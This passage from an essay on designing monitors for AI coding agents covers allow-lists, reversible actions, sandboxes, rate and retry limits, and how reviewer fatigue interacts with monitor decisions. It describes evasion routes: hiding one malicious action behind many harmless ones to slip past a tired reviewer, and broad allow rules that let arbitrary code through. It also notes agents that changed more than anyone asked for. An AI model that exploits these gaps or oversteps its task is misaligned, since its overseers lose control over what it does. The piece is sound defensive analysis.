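Many flagged actions are the same few harmless commands. If queries to a company's own build server make up half of them, developers can verify those queries in advance and put them on a list of actions the monitor allows without review. The load on the second stage then falls from 170 to 85 flagged actions a second, and the shortage disappears. The list has to apply at every budget, or the monitor would allow some actions only when compute was short. Proofs supplied by whoever submits an action, like those for the Linux kernel, could extend the list to actions nobody has seen before.

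A single broad entry can make the list unsafe. Users who allow every Python command have in effect allowed everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Each entry should describe an action with fixed effects. Claude Code's auto mode ignores users' allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, so those commands still go to the classifier.

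### Making actions reversible

A developer can also reduce H, which raises the threshold and lets the monitor allow more actions on the same evidence. If the system moves a deleted folder to a store the agent cannot reach, restoring it takes 10 minutes instead of 80 hours, and the threshold for the deletion rises from 0.04% to 17%. The monitor then allows an unchecked deletion with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which it would previously have refused.

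In a stronger version that keeps the condition intact, the agent works on a copy of the project, and the monitor decides only whether the changes may leave the copy. A slow check no longer interrupts the agent, because the check can finish any time before the changes are released. Sandboxes already do something similar. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

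This does not help with actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or publishing a password, and it does not keep an agent to its task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folder but changed more than anyone asked for. Those changes are easy to reverse only if someone notices them, so the study suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

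### Limits on incoming work

Limits on each customer protect the others but don't add capacity. In the example where one customer suddenly sends 85 extra flagged actions a second, a monitor with a fair limit would use its 15 spare reviews on that customer and refuse the other 70 actions, and the other customers would lose nothing. However, a fixed limit can lead to refusals while machines are idle, and Google notes that simple limits often don't account for the state of the whole service. The operator can avoid some of this waste by applying the limits only when the second stage is full.

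Retries also need limits. Google recommends random and increasing delays between attempts, a maximum number of attempts per request, and a limit on retries across the whole program, such as 60 a minute. Only one layer of the software should retry. If an agent, the program that runs it and the library that calls the monitor each make four attempts, a single action can produce 64 requests. *RetryGuard* (2025) finds that retries increase very steeply as soon as load exceeds capacity, so an operator can detect an overload early by counting them.

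### Human review and its limits

People can review a few of the refused actions, but reviewing 70 a second, at 30 seconds each, would take 2,100 people working without a break.

Turan simulated what happens when a system sends one reviewer too many actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first. After a certain number of reviews, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. The system allows any action that it does not send to the reviewer.

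| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that people tire, and Turan did not test it on real reviewers. The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session fits the assumption, but real reviewers apparently start far below perfect.

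Turan's system can only ask the reviewer or allow the action, so it must allow some dangerous actions to avoid overloading the reviewer. A conservative monitor can also refuse, so it can send the reviewer only as many actions as they can read carefully and keep the rest blocked.

In another of Turan's simulations, sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer also made it harder for an attacker to hide one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. If the monitor instead stopped sending actions once the reviewer reached 25, the malicious action would remain blocked, along with any harmless ones that arrived after it.

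The 25 reviews should go to decisions that people consider carefully. As noted earlier, Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. One question about a plan to replace a database table is likely to get a better answer than 20 questions about the commands that carry it out. The monitor would still need to check that the commands match the plan.
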